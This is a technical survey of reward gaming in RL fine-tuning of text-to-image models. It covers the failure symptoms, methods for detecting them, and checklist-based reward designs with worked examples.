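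*GDRO* also compares pictures from the two methods at the same reward and finds that those from its own method keep much more of the requested detail. If that holds up, the reward is a poor measure of how far gaming has gone, because two models can score the same even when one is far worse. However, *GDRO* and *GRPO-Guard* both promote alternatives to the methods they criticise, and their evidence about how the pictures look is mostly selected examples. The results also depend on settings such as the KL penalty, so they do not show that every run on a lettering reward ends this way.

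Clark and colleagues deliberately provoked a similar effect. They trained a generator on prompts such as "mouse", with a reward for pictures that an image classifier labelled as a cat. The generator mostly kept the shape of a mouse and gave it cat-like texture, because this classifier relies more on texture than on shape. A person would have seen an odd mouse, but the classifier labelled it a cat. More generally, training takes the easiest route to a higher score, which often depends on some quirk of the scorer.

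### Deformed objects under every reward

Colour and composition varied with the reward, but Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts under all four rewards. Their examples include impossibly bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a universal failure of current rewards.

The scorers do little to discourage such artifacts during training because they often fail to penalise them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a clean picture with one containing an artifact. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since a racket with a warped frame is still recognisable as a racket.

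It is less clear that training made the artifacts more common. Hong and colleagues built a detector for them and tracked its score during training. They report that no existing reward produced a meaningful improvement, so the artifacts persisted. Scores on EvalAlign, a benchmark that grades how plausible a picture's content is, also changed little, and in both directions. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.764 before training, 0.757 after training on HPS and 0.783 after training on Grounding DINO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, HPS lowered the score from 0.869 to 0.854. The evidence therefore suggests more strongly that the rewards fail to correct existing artifacts than that they teach the models to produce new ones.

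Other artifacts are easier to attribute to training. *GRPO-Guard* shows distinct horizontal and vertical stripes across pictures from a model trained with DanceGRPO, and people with distorted body proportions in other examples. Such stripes are presumably rare in the base model's pictures, so someone comparing the two models' pictures should notice them quickly.

Training can also lead a generator to add normal-looking things that are not in the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tested a reward model that scores the generator's internal representation of a picture instead of the finished pixels. Late in training, at step 780, the generator was inserting people into scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and its style was drifting towards animation. The paper also found that this reward model tends to score attractive pictures with small mismatches above plainer ones that follow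 the prompt exactly, so a well-drawn extra person would probably reduce the reward only slightly. Artifact detectors would not help much, because there may be nothing wrong with how the person looks.

### Missing content in FLUX.2

The early preference models were small and trained on limited data, so a natural response is to build a much better one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this approach in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of them work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people choose between pictures without knowing which models made them. They trained a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 5 million of these votes to predict preferences, then used it as the only reward for FLUX.2-dev, a strong recent generator with 32 billion parameters. A separate run used PickScore alone.

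Training lasted 150 rounds. In each round, the generator made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, 1,152 in total. Every 30 rounds, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the generator with the base model on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. A win rate of 50% means no overall improvement by this measure.

The rewards kept rising in both runs, but judged quality soon levelled off and then fell. The model trained on Arena's preference model won 50.7% of comparisons at its best checkpoint, and the model trained on PickScore peaked at 46.1%. Despite long training and a large increase in reward, neither model was clearly better than the one they started from.

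When faithfulness and aesthetics were judged separately, faithfulness to the prompt was below 50% in both runs and kept getting worse. Under Arena's preference model, aesthetics stayed level with the base model or above it. Sample pictures show the model adding generic decoration and leaving out requested content. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single score, in which gains in attractiveness, which are easier to achieve, make up for lost content. A reward with fixed weights for each quality would be expected to fail in the same way, though the preference model has no explicit weights.

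A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave the PickScore model 51.7% and the Arena model 41.7%, reversing Gemini's order. Which preference model is the worse reward therefore depends on the judge. More importantly, neither judge's scores showed a clear improvement over the base model in either run. Each run used a single random seed, and the study reports human votes only for models trained on mixed rewards, so it has no direct human evaluation of these two.

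Ban and colleagues got a worse result on a second generator, Ideogram 4. They trained it on Arena's preference model and a lettering reward, which they added because training was damaging the text in its images. Gemini chose the trained model's images over the base model's in only 26.6% of comparisons. Since the preference model was built from millions of recent votes on real prompts, more data of the same kind seems unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

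### CLIP score as the only reward

There is little published evidence that training on CLIP score alone makes pictures worse. Papers more often report using CLIP score to counter the gaming of other rewards. *DanceGRPO* added it to HPS-v2.1 and produced more natural pictures than with HPS-v2.1 alone. *TextCraftor* (2024), which trains Stable Diffusion's text encoder, found that training on the aesthetic score or PickScore alone earned exceptionally high rewards but tended to produce one particular image that scored well. A constraint based on CLIP prevented this collapse under all three rewards tested.

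CLIP would help against collapse because a single image cannot match many different prompts, so repeating it lowers the CLIP score when the prompts vary. The reason it would help against an oily finish is less clear, since the finish has little to do with the prompt. The CLIP term may simply weaken the influence of HPS, in which case another score might have worked about as well. *DanceGRPO* offers sample pictures as evidence of the benefit, and the same change only partly corrected the oversaturation in Wang and colleagues' run.

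CLIP score may also have had little influence in some mixtures. *AR-GRPO* (2025) rounds the CLIP and HPSv2 scores in its mixed reward to three levels (0.5, 1 and 1.5) to limit gaming. During training, the HPSv2 reward clearly rose while the CLIP reward stayed roughly level, so CLIP score was probably not gamed. It could still be gamed if it were the only reward.

Some results with CLIP as the main reward were good. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports notable gains in counting and in attaching attributes to the right objects, despite CLIP's known weakness at both. The paper's explanation is that GRPO only needs CLIP to rank the pictures in a group correctly, not to give accurate absolute scores. In a test of this explanation using ten correct pictures of N items, CLIP consistently scored prompts asking for N higher than prompts asking for half or twice as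 many.

However, this test is fairly easy, because four cups are much easier to tell from eight than from five. It also changes the prompt while keeping the picture fixed, which is the reverse of what happens in training. CLIP can evidently teach a weak generator to get closer to the right number, but the test doesn't show that it could correct a generator that is regularly off by one.

The closest case to a documented failure is the CLIP-only run in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, in which HPSv2 fell slightly while CLIP score rose. That is a warning sign, but HPSv2 is an unreliable measure, and such a small drop could have many explanations. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on scorers like CLIP and HPS-v2.1 keeps raising the score while real quality deteriorates.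 It bases this claim on how tightly both scorers cluster similar images, and it treats the two together, so it does not settle whether the same is true of CLIP alone.

CLIP makes errors and scores some meaningless pictures above genuine matches, so there is still good reason to expect gaming in a long enough training run. Clear cases may be lacking only because people now rarely train for long on CLIP score alone.

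### Symptoms by reward

Some of these symptoms come from a single set of sample pictures. The garbled lettering and photographic drift in the last row appeared after Ban and colleagues added checklists to the preference model, so preference-only training did not cause them.

| Symptom | Reward during training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar pictures again and again | Aesthetic predictor; PickScore | Clark and colleagues; *TextCraftor* |
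| Excess detail and fine noise | ImageReward | Zhang and colleagues |
| Narrower range of skin tones | ImageReward | Zhang and colleagues |
| Oversaturated colours | HPS, HPSv2 | Hong and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| "Oily" finish | HPS-v2.1 | *DanceGRPO* |
| Unnatural dark style | UnifiedReward | Wang and colleagues |
| Simple scenes built around the requested objects | Grounding DINO; ORM | Hong and colleagues |
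| Flat drawings on plain backgrounds | GenEval checks | *GDRO* |
| Oversized lettering that crowds out the scene | Text recognition | *GDRO*; *GRPO-Guard* |
| Duplicated limbs, bent or merged objects | HPS; Grounding DINO; ORM; HPS with Grounding DINO | Hong and colleagues |
| Unrequested people, drift towards animation | Reward model that scores internal representations | *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* |
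| Generic decoration, missing content | Arena's preference model | Ban and colleagues |
| Garbled lettering, photographic style in place of the requested one | Preference model with checklists | Ban and colleagues |

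## How to detect gaming

The training chart shows none of these symptoms, because the proxy reward keeps rising. A developer can look for them by testing the scorer before training, tracking other scores and the variety of the pictures during training, and comparing the finished policy with the base model afterwards. The later checks take more work, but they reflect what people see more closely than the early ones, which catch only some faults.

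### Before training: pairs of sound and defective pictures

The first test needs no training run. It compares the reward's scores for two pictures made from the same prompt, one sound and one with a visible defect, to see which is higher. Hong and colleagues ran this test on 202 human-labelled pairs. A scorer received 1 point for rating the sound picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and its accuracy was the average over all pairs.

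| Scorer, best first | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' artifact detector | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
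| MANIQA (image quality) | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

UnifiedReward, for example, was right on 86 of 202 pairs and tied on 92. Ties count as half, so its accuracy is (86 + 46) / 202 = 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5, plus or minus about 0.07 by chance with this many pairs. HPS and DeQA fall within that range, so they are no better than guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA fall below it, so training on either could make artifacts more common.

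Accuracy alone does not show how many of a reward model's failures are ties and how many are errors. ImageReward and UnifiedReward have similar accuracy, but ImageReward rarely gives a tie and was wrong on 62 pairs, while UnifiedReward was wrong on only 24. When UnifiedReward did score the two pictures differently, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward. Its weakness is that it often gives both pictures the same score.

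If a picture of a sound racket and one of a bent racket both score 1.0, they get the same advantage, so the update does nothing to discourage the bend. In a composite reward, when two pictures tie on one score, the other scores determine which gets the higher reward. One of Hong and colleagues' pairs shows a wooden table and a fabric hat. Grounding DINO gave both pictures 1.0, while HPS gave the sound one 0.2878 and the defective one 0.2893. The sum of the two scores would be 0.0015 higher for the defective picture. In a group containing only these two, GRPO would normalize the rewards, so this small gap would produce as large an update as a big one.

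The artifact detector is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled pictures. If any of those also appear in the test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 overstates how well the detector would do on new pictures. Even so, it gave the defective picture the higher score in almost a fifth of the pairs.

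These pairs only test for structural artifacts. A developer could add pairs for other known faults, comparing natural colours with oversaturated ones, two cups with three, or a well-designed poster with one filled by its lettering. Failing such a test is a good reason to replace the scorer or add another. Passing is less conclusive, because training may lead to kinds of pictures that nobody thought to include.

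### During training: the proxy reward against held-out scores

Once training starts, the basic check is to plot the proxy reward next to scores that training does not use. The approach goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which compared proxy rewards for language models with scores from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement.

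*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one scorer and graded its pictures with a second, held-out scorer, a method it calls cross-reward generalization. It plots the held-out score against the training reward instead of time, so fast and slow methods can be compared at the same training reward. It treats a held-out score that falls, or rises only slowly, as a sign of gaming. A slow rise is hard to interpret in a single run, though, because nobody knows how fast the score should rise.

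The three pairings they tested also show how easy it is to choose a poor held-out score. They graded the run trained on the aesthetic score with ImageReward, the run trained on HPSv2 with PickScore, and the run trained on PickScore with HPSv2. HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of CLIP, and according to *ReNO* (2024) they use the same size of image encoder, ViT-H/14. In the last two tests, a picture that scores too high on the training reward may well score too high on the held-out score too. More usefully, they repeated the first test on animals missing from the training prompts, which shows whether a change extends beyond those prompts.

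*GRPO-Guard* combines three held-out scores into one, which it calls the gold score. Each score is divided by the base model's value, and the three ratios are averaged:

gold score = ⅓ × (HPSv2 / HPSv2_base + ImageReward / ImageReward_base + UnifiedReward / UnifiedReward_base)

The base model therefore scores 1. When Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, HPSv2 fell from 0.293 to 0.236, ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.85 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.05. The ratios are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92, which average 0.84. The paper's five runs with existing methods gave these results:

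| Generator and method | Training reward | Reward before and after | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Lettering | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Lettering | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 |

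In four of the five runs, the gold score fell as the training reward rose. *GARDO* (2025) likewise reports that Flow-GRPO loses real image quality when trained on a lettering reward. The size of the fall is not a reliable measure of how much the images have degraded. *GRPO-Guard* describes the pictures from these methods as unusable, although the gold score fell by only 4% to 16%. The point where the two scores diverge is more informative, because it shows which checkpoints to inspect.

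Combining the scores brings back some problems of composite rewards. In the PickScore run, ImageReward rose by 32%, HPSv2 by 12% and UnifiedReward by 5%, so ImageReward accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Dividing by the base value also works badly when that value is close to zero. In the ReFL run on Stable Diffusion 2, ImageReward started so close to zero that this formula would show a more than sevenfold improvement. Plotting the scores separately avoids both problems.

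The PickScore run also shows the risk of relying on these curves. Its gold score rose to 1.16, but sample pictures show distorted bodies and faces that are nearly identical across random seeds. Scores from scorers with a different encoder also rose, as in the FLUX.1-dev run on HPSv2, so using a different encoder does not remove the risk of a shared blind spot.

One likely reason is that preference models trained on similar human choices learn similar preferences. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found signs of this in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture. A model trained on data selected by HPSv2 beat most competitors when public reward models graded the outputs. GPT-4's grades gave a similar result for one inpainting generator, but for another they mostly favored the model trained on data selected by PickScore. The paper suggests that HPSv2 and many other scorers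 may share biases. GPT-4 has its own biases, so the disagreement does not show which grades were right.

Held-out scores are therefore more useful when they measure something different from the proxy. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that PickScore tracks visual appeal far more than exact fit to the prompt, while ImageReward puts more weight on fit. A developer training on PickScore would learn more from a set of questions about the requested content than from another preference score. For a checklist reward, a similarly useful check is the exploitation rate, which is roughly how often stronger judges reject criteria that the training judge passed.

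*GRPO-Guard* computes its quality scores on the PickScore validation prompts even for models trained on GenEval or lettering, which can reveal damage to ordinary pictures. Using the same evaluation prompts and random seeds throughout training makes changes between checkpoints easier to see.

### During training: tests for lost variety

Scoring pictures one at a time cannot reveal that a generator keeps drawing the same face. Testing for that requires several pictures per prompt. A separate model turns each picture into a vector, and the average distance between the vectors measures how much the pictures differ.

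*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) makes 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts and averages the squared distance over all 780 pairs for each prompt:

variety = average of ‖e_i − e_j‖² over all pairs i < j

Here e_i is the vector for picture i. The paper calculates this once with CLIP and once with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned on human judgements of how similar pictures look. DreamSim is the safer choice when the training reward is based on CLIP.

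The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, is easier to interpret because it estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all N pictures, divided by N. With λ₁ to λ_N for the eigenvalues of that table,

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score for eight pictures ranges from 1, when they are identical, to 8, when they have nothing in common. Two groups of four, identical within each group and entirely different between groups, score 2. Seven copies and one different picture score about 1.46, so one different picture does little to hide a collapse. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) calculates the score on eight pictures per prompt, using features from the image encoder DINOv2. It also reports a similarity measure from a copy-detection model, where values near 1 mean low variety.

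These numbers are hard to interpret without the base model's result under the same settings, since some prompts leave less room for variety than others. A generator may also score higher on variety because it ignores part of the prompt or adds random defects, so the variety score needs to be paired with a measure of how well the images match the prompt.

Measuring variety within each prompt can miss a style that spreads across all prompts. If every scene turns dark and glossy, the pictures for one prompt may still differ in layout. Measuring variety across many prompts, using one picture from each, would help to catch this. Small but important features need their own test, such as comparing cropped faces, because a repeated face may have little effect on the vector for a whole picture. Counting skin tones would likewise make it easier to detect their narrower range after training on ImageReward.

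### After training: blind comparison with the base model

Held-out scores rate pictures one at a time. A more direct test asks which of two pictures is better, the policy's or the base model's, without revealing which model made which. In the tests by Ban and colleagues, the judge compares the pictures on criteria such as faithfulness, lettering and overall quality, then names a winner for each of the two orders. Winning in both orders counts as 1, losing in both as 0, and a verdict that changes with the order as ½:

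win rate = (pairs won in both orders + ½ × pairs with changed verdicts) / all pairs

Reversing the order of the two pictures can change many verdicts. One of their models, trained on a preference reward together with checklists, had a win rate of 64.2% on about 1,000 prompts, with 204 clear losses. If a clear loss means losing in both orders and a changed verdict counts as half a win, the model had about 488 clear wins, and the winner depended on the order in the other 308 pairs, or about three in ten.

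A judge from a second model family guards against the possibility that the first judge favors the same qualities as the reward. For the FLUX.2 model trained only on Arena's preference model, the 95% interval for the win rate was 48.0% to 53.3% with Gemini as the judge and 39.4% to 44.1% with GPT-5.4. These intervals do not overlap, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. For a version of Ideogram 4 trained on Arena's preference model, a faithfulness checklist and a lettering reward, the win rate was 40.1% with Gemini and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident in a result that the other contradicted.

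When judges disagree like this, people have to decide, but the number of comparisons limits what a human test can show. With n pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 pairs, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. A policy that wins 55 of 100 comparisons may therefore be no better than its base model. *GRPO-Guard* used 100 pairs to compare its method with existing ones. People judged image quality, fit to the prompt and overall quality separately, which can expose a model whose images look better but follow the prompt less closely. *ROCM* (2025) had ten participants judge 300 pairs.

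Human votes also help gauge how far to trust the model judges. In blind voting on Arena's leaderboard, the final FLUX.2 model from Ban and colleagues, trained on mixed rewards, scored 69 points higher than the base model. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Its win rate was 66.0% with Gemini as the judge and 57.2% with GPT-5.4, so the human result falls between the two. This comparison is approximate because the voters compared each model with many others, not just its base.

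Choosing the best checkpoint on the prompts used to report results can make a model look better than it is. Ban and colleagues used Gemini to pick the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts they used for their main results. When they tested the chosen model on 791 public prompts not used in training or selection, its win rate fell from 66.0% to 60.1%. They think it fell because the public prompts are simpler, but selection may also have contributed. Using fresh prompts for the final comparison guards against this selection bias.

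### Reading the losses

A win rate measures how often the policy loses, but finding out why requires looking at the images. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the model that had won 64.2% of its comparisons and found two recurring problems. The model added unrequested, garbled lettering, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also tended towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. For a prompt that named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept her style, while the trained model produced something close to a photograph.

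A judge can check a single picture for garbled lettering by answering a yes-or-no question. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one picture because there is no clear point at which an illustration becomes too realistic. Ban and colleagues therefore had the judge compare the policy's picture with one from the base model for the same prompt, again in both orders. They used this test only when the prompt asked for a non-photographic style.

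Asking the same question about pictures from both models turns an impression into a measurement. If 2% of the base model's pictures contain garbled text and 9% of the policy's do, training has probably made the fault more common. If both figures are 9%, the policy inherited it. (These percentages are invented.)

Each change to the reward requires a new audit, because the failures change too. Ban and colleagues trained a second model with detectors for these two habits in its reward. The number of clear losses did not fall, and only 92 of the second model's 234 were on prompts where the first model had also lost.

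If the judge overrates a glossy finish as much as the reward does, pictures with that fault will count as wins, and an audit that covers only losses will miss them. Having people review a random sample of wins would help to find them.

| Signal | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward often ties on sound and defective pairs | The scorer does not register the defect | Test a scorer from another family on the same pairs |
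| The reward often prefers the defective picture | Something else in the picture raises its score | Sort the errors by colour, detail and style |
| The proxy rises while a held-out score falls | Narrow gains, possibly gaming | Inspect pictures from the checkpoints where the curves separate |
| The proxy and a related held-out score both rise | Real improvement or a shared blind spot | Add a score that measures something else |
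| Quality scores rise while variety falls | The policy is settling on one high-scoring look | View many seeds for one prompt, then one seed for many prompts |
| Verdicts often change with picture order | Very similar pictures, or a judge biased by position | Use more pairs and ask people about the changed verdicts |
| Two judges disagree about the win rate | The judges value different things | Compare their verdicts by criterion, then run a human test |
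| The overall win rate is near 50% but faithfulness is lower | Gains in looks are offsetting lost content | Check the requested objects and attributes one by one |
| The same fault recurs among the losses | A habit from training or an inherited weakness | Measure how often it occurs in both models |

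## Building a reward from separate criteria

Checking the requested objects and attributes one by one can also serve as the reward. How much such a checklist differs from an ordinary composite reward depends on who writes its questions, what counts as an answer, and how the answers are combined into one number.

### Question lists before reinforcement learning

Researchers first used such lists to evaluate finished generators. In TIFA (Hu et al., 2023), a language model writes questions about the prompt, another model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. The Davidsonian Scene Graph (Cho et al., 2023) adds dependencies between questions, so a question about an object's colour counts only if the object is in the picture. Without this rule, a model shown a red bowl and no cup might still answer yes to "Is the cup red?", and the picture would get credit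 for the colour of a missing object.

Strong generators now pass most questions of this kind when the prompts are simple. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested 11 leading systems with one judge. The systems scored between 84% and 95% on the Davidsonian Scene Graph's prompts, but between 52% and 86% on a new set of real users' prompts, which average about 430 words and 30 questions each.

Easy prompts are a problem for training too, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce if every picture in a group passes every item. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report on an image generator from Tencent's WeChat, describes filtering prompts before training. The developers generated pictures for each candidate prompt and kept only the prompts whose average reward fell within a target range and whose reward varied enough from picture to picture.

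### RubricRL step by step

Feng and colleagues use OpenAI's o4-mini both to write the criteria and to judge the pictures:

1. o4-mini reads the prompt along with eight aspects that might matter, including object counts, attributes, lettering, placement and aesthetic quality. It proposes up to ten criteria.
2. It repeats this several times with the aspects in a different random order, which reduces the effect of their position in the list. Feng and colleagues pool the proposals and discard unclear or malformed ones.
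3. o4-mini picks the ten most relevant criteria from the pool.
4. For each picture, o4-mini takes one criterion at a time and answers 1 if the picture fully meets it or 0 if it clearly fails.
5. The reward is the mean of the ten answers:

R = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀) / 10

Feng and colleagues describe a prompt-adaptive weighting in their abstract, but this formula gives every criterion the same weight. The weighting adapts, in effect, through the criteria o4-mini selects, because an aspect with two criteria counts twice as much as an aspect with one. In their sample list for a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog, counting gets two criteria, one for each animal, while aesthetic quality gets one.

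The selection instructions reserve six or seven of the ten places for criteria about fidelity to the prompt and the rest for criteria about visual quality. They prioritize GenEval for the fidelity criteria and DPG-Bench for the quality criteria. Feng and colleagues report their results on these same two benchmarks, so the reward measures much the same things as the tests. This makes higher benchmark scores weaker evidence of improvement on ordinary prompts.

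Feng and colleagues had ten annotators check 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. They found that 98.1% of the criteria were consistent with the prompt and 0.95% contained an invented constraint, and that o4-mini agreed with people in 94.8% of cases.

At an error rate of 5.2% per answer, about 41% of pictures would have at least one wrong answer out of ten (1 − 0.948¹⁰) if the errors were independent. An error that affects every picture in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. Errors that some pictures trigger more than others are harmful because training can make those pictures more common.

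The annotators checked whether the listed criteria belonged, but not whether the list covered everything a person would care about, so the 98.1% is not evidence that the list is complete.

Feng and colleagues also varied the number of criteria and the judge, using a 3.8-billion-parameter generator that scored 76.2% on GenEval before training. It reached 78.7% with four criteria per prompt, 83.3% with eight, 84.7% with ten and 84.3% with twelve. The difference between ten and twelve is probably too small to matter. Replacing o4-mini as the judge with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reduced the result to 79.1%, so a weak judge lowered the score almost as much as cutting the criteria from ten to four.

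### A prompt worked through to the update

Take the prompt "two red cups to the left of a white plate on a wooden table", and suppose that the policy makes four pictures. Picture A follows the prompt but is blurred. B is attractive but has a third cup. C is right in every respect, and D is attractive but has no plate. With invented criteria in the style of RubricRL, the judge might answer as follows:

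| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are exactly two cups | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| There is exactly one plate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both cups are red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The plate is white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The table is wooden | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cups are left of the plate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The cups stand on the table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lighting and background suit the scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
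| The objects look physically plausible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The picture is sharp, attractive and free of defects | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Advantage** | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.99 | −1.39 |

The blur and the extra cup lower the reward by the same amount, although most people would probably mind one more than the other. B gets a positive advantage despite its third cup, so this update makes pictures with a third cup slightly more likely. B is above average only because D is so much worse. Once most pictures in a group are as good as C, a third cup puts a picture below average, and training makes third cups less likely.

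If the judge mistakes the colour of a white napkin in D for the plate's colour and passes that criterion, D scores 0.8 and the advantages of A and B drop to zero.

### Questions that depend on one another

Ban and colleagues prevent that mistake with the dependency-ordered checklist from *Arena-T2I Hard*. Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions once for each prompt, before training. Each question covers one visual property, and the list has to cover every detail in the prompt without adding anything the prompt does not mention or imply. Questions about whether an object exists come first. A question about its colour depends on that answer, and a question about how two objects are placed depends on both objects being there. If q is a question and y_q its score, then

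y_q = 0 if any question that q depends on scored 0; otherwise y_q = 1 for "yes" and 0 for any other answer

The reward is again the share of questions that score 1. The 10,000 training prompts produced 182,230 questions, an average of 18.2 per prompt and up to 70 for the longest.

For the prompt about the cups, such a list might contain ten questions. The first three would be whether there are cups, whether there are two and whether they are red. The next three would be whether there is a plate, whether it is white and whether the cups are to its left. The last four could cover the table, its material, and whether the cups and the plate stand on it. D now fails four of the ten questions and scores 0.6. B scores 0.9. A and C both score 1.0 because the list covers only content, so a separate reward has to handle the blur. The advantages become +0.66 for A and C, +0.13 for B and −1.45 for D.

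A missing object now lowers the score more if the prompt describes it in more detail, which seems sensible, since people usually describe what matters to them. But a wrong answer from the judge also has a larger effect when it comes near the top of the list. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asks for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, skulls, cassettes and keys. Half of its 16 questions ask about the mandala or depend on it, so if the judge failed to recognise the mandala, the picture could score at most 0.5.

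To choose a judge, *Arena-T2I Hard* had a person answer 1,810 such questions about pictures for 100 prompts. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. The paper chose Qwen because it is easier to run at training scale. Answering all the questions about a picture in one call was slightly more accurate than answering them separately and took much less compute, despite the risk that one impression would influence every answer. RubricRL's separate calls may therefore be unnecessary.

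Which model writes the questions seems to matter less. When GPT-5.4 wrote new questions for all 310 benchmark prompts, scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none of the 11 systems moved more than one place in the ranking. This is reassuring for comparing generators, but training requires ranking several pictures that one generator made for the same prompt, which is harder. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that nobody audited the questions they trained on.

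### Learned weights and graded scores

Equal weights are convenient, but there is no reason to expect them to match what people care about. *AutoRubric-T2I* learns its weights from 256 pairs of pictures in which people chose the better one. A vision-language model explains each choice and turns its explanations into general rules. A judge then scores both pictures on every rule by its probability of answering "yes".

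Let Δ_ij be the difference between the two pictures of pair i on rule j, and let z_i be 1 or −1 depending on which picture people preferred. The method looks for the weights w_j that minimise

λ Σ_j |w_j| + Σ_i log(1 + exp(−z_i Σ_j w_j Δ_ij))

The second term is small when the weighted scores rank the pairs as people did. The first term, whose strength λ the developer sets, penalizes every weight, which reduces the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. The method keeps the rules with the largest positive weights and finds pairs that they still rank wrongly. It then prompts the vision-language model to identify missing rules, adds them and repeats the calculation.

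The weights are fitted to people's choices because sensible-looking criteria may predict those choices badly. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports that judges working from instructions alone can be up to 10% worse than preference models at predicting which picture people chose. However, this fitting may bring back the problems of preference models. If the people who made those 256 choices mostly picked the more attractive picture, the weights will favour attractiveness too.

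The rules also have to work for every prompt, so none can include a detail from one prompt, such as two cups. They have to be general, such as "all requested objects are present in the right number", and the judge has to work out what that means for each prompt.

Another option is to grade each item. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, trained a model that reads a prompt and two pictures, then writes a rubric and applies it. For each dimension, the rubric contains a weight and a description of what the scores from 0 to 4 mean. The weights add up to 1, and a picture's total is

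S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N

If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, an image with scores of 4, 2 and 3 gets a reward of 3.2, while an image with scores of 2, 4 and 4 gets 3.0. Graded scores can reward partial progress. If the prompt asks for two red cups, a picture with one red and one blue cup can score higher than a picture with two blue cups, although both would fail a yes-or-no criterion.

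However, a 2 is harder to tell from a 3 than a yes is from a no. When Feng and colleagues replaced yes-or-no answers with continuous scores, their GenEval result fell from 84.7% to 81.7%. They report that pass-or-fail decisions worked better for counting, while finer scores gave more useful feedback on colour. GenEval itself marks pictures as right or wrong, so this comparison may somewhat favour yes-or-no answers.

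The model in *RubricRM* writes each rubric with both pictures as input, so its standards could change from one pair to the next. Its training examples came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given people's preference for each pair and wrote a rubric that led to it. Some of these rubrics may therefore give reasons that had little to do with why people chose the picture. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation in GRPO, since a group of 24 pictures, the size that Ban and colleagues use, contains 276 pairs.

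### Judging a group of pictures together

*WeLM-Image*, by contrast, generates the list of criteria for a prompt before any picture exists and uses the same list for every picture of that prompt, so the standard cannot shift to suit a particular picture. The generator picks criteria from a prepared pool of dimensions, which includes negation, a known weakness of CLIP, and weights them by their importance to the prompt.

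The judge then looks at all the pictures in a group at once and gives a decision, with supporting evidence, on each criterion for each picture. According to the paper, this makes small differences easier to see and avoids inconsistency between separate calls. Both reasons fit GRPO, which needs only a comparison within the group. However, a verdict may depend on the other pictures. A slightly bent racket could pass in a group of badly bent ones and fail in a group of straight ones. The pass rate would then no longer show whether the policy is improving.

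| Design | Criteria | Answers | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Ten for each prompt | 0 or 1 | Plain mean |
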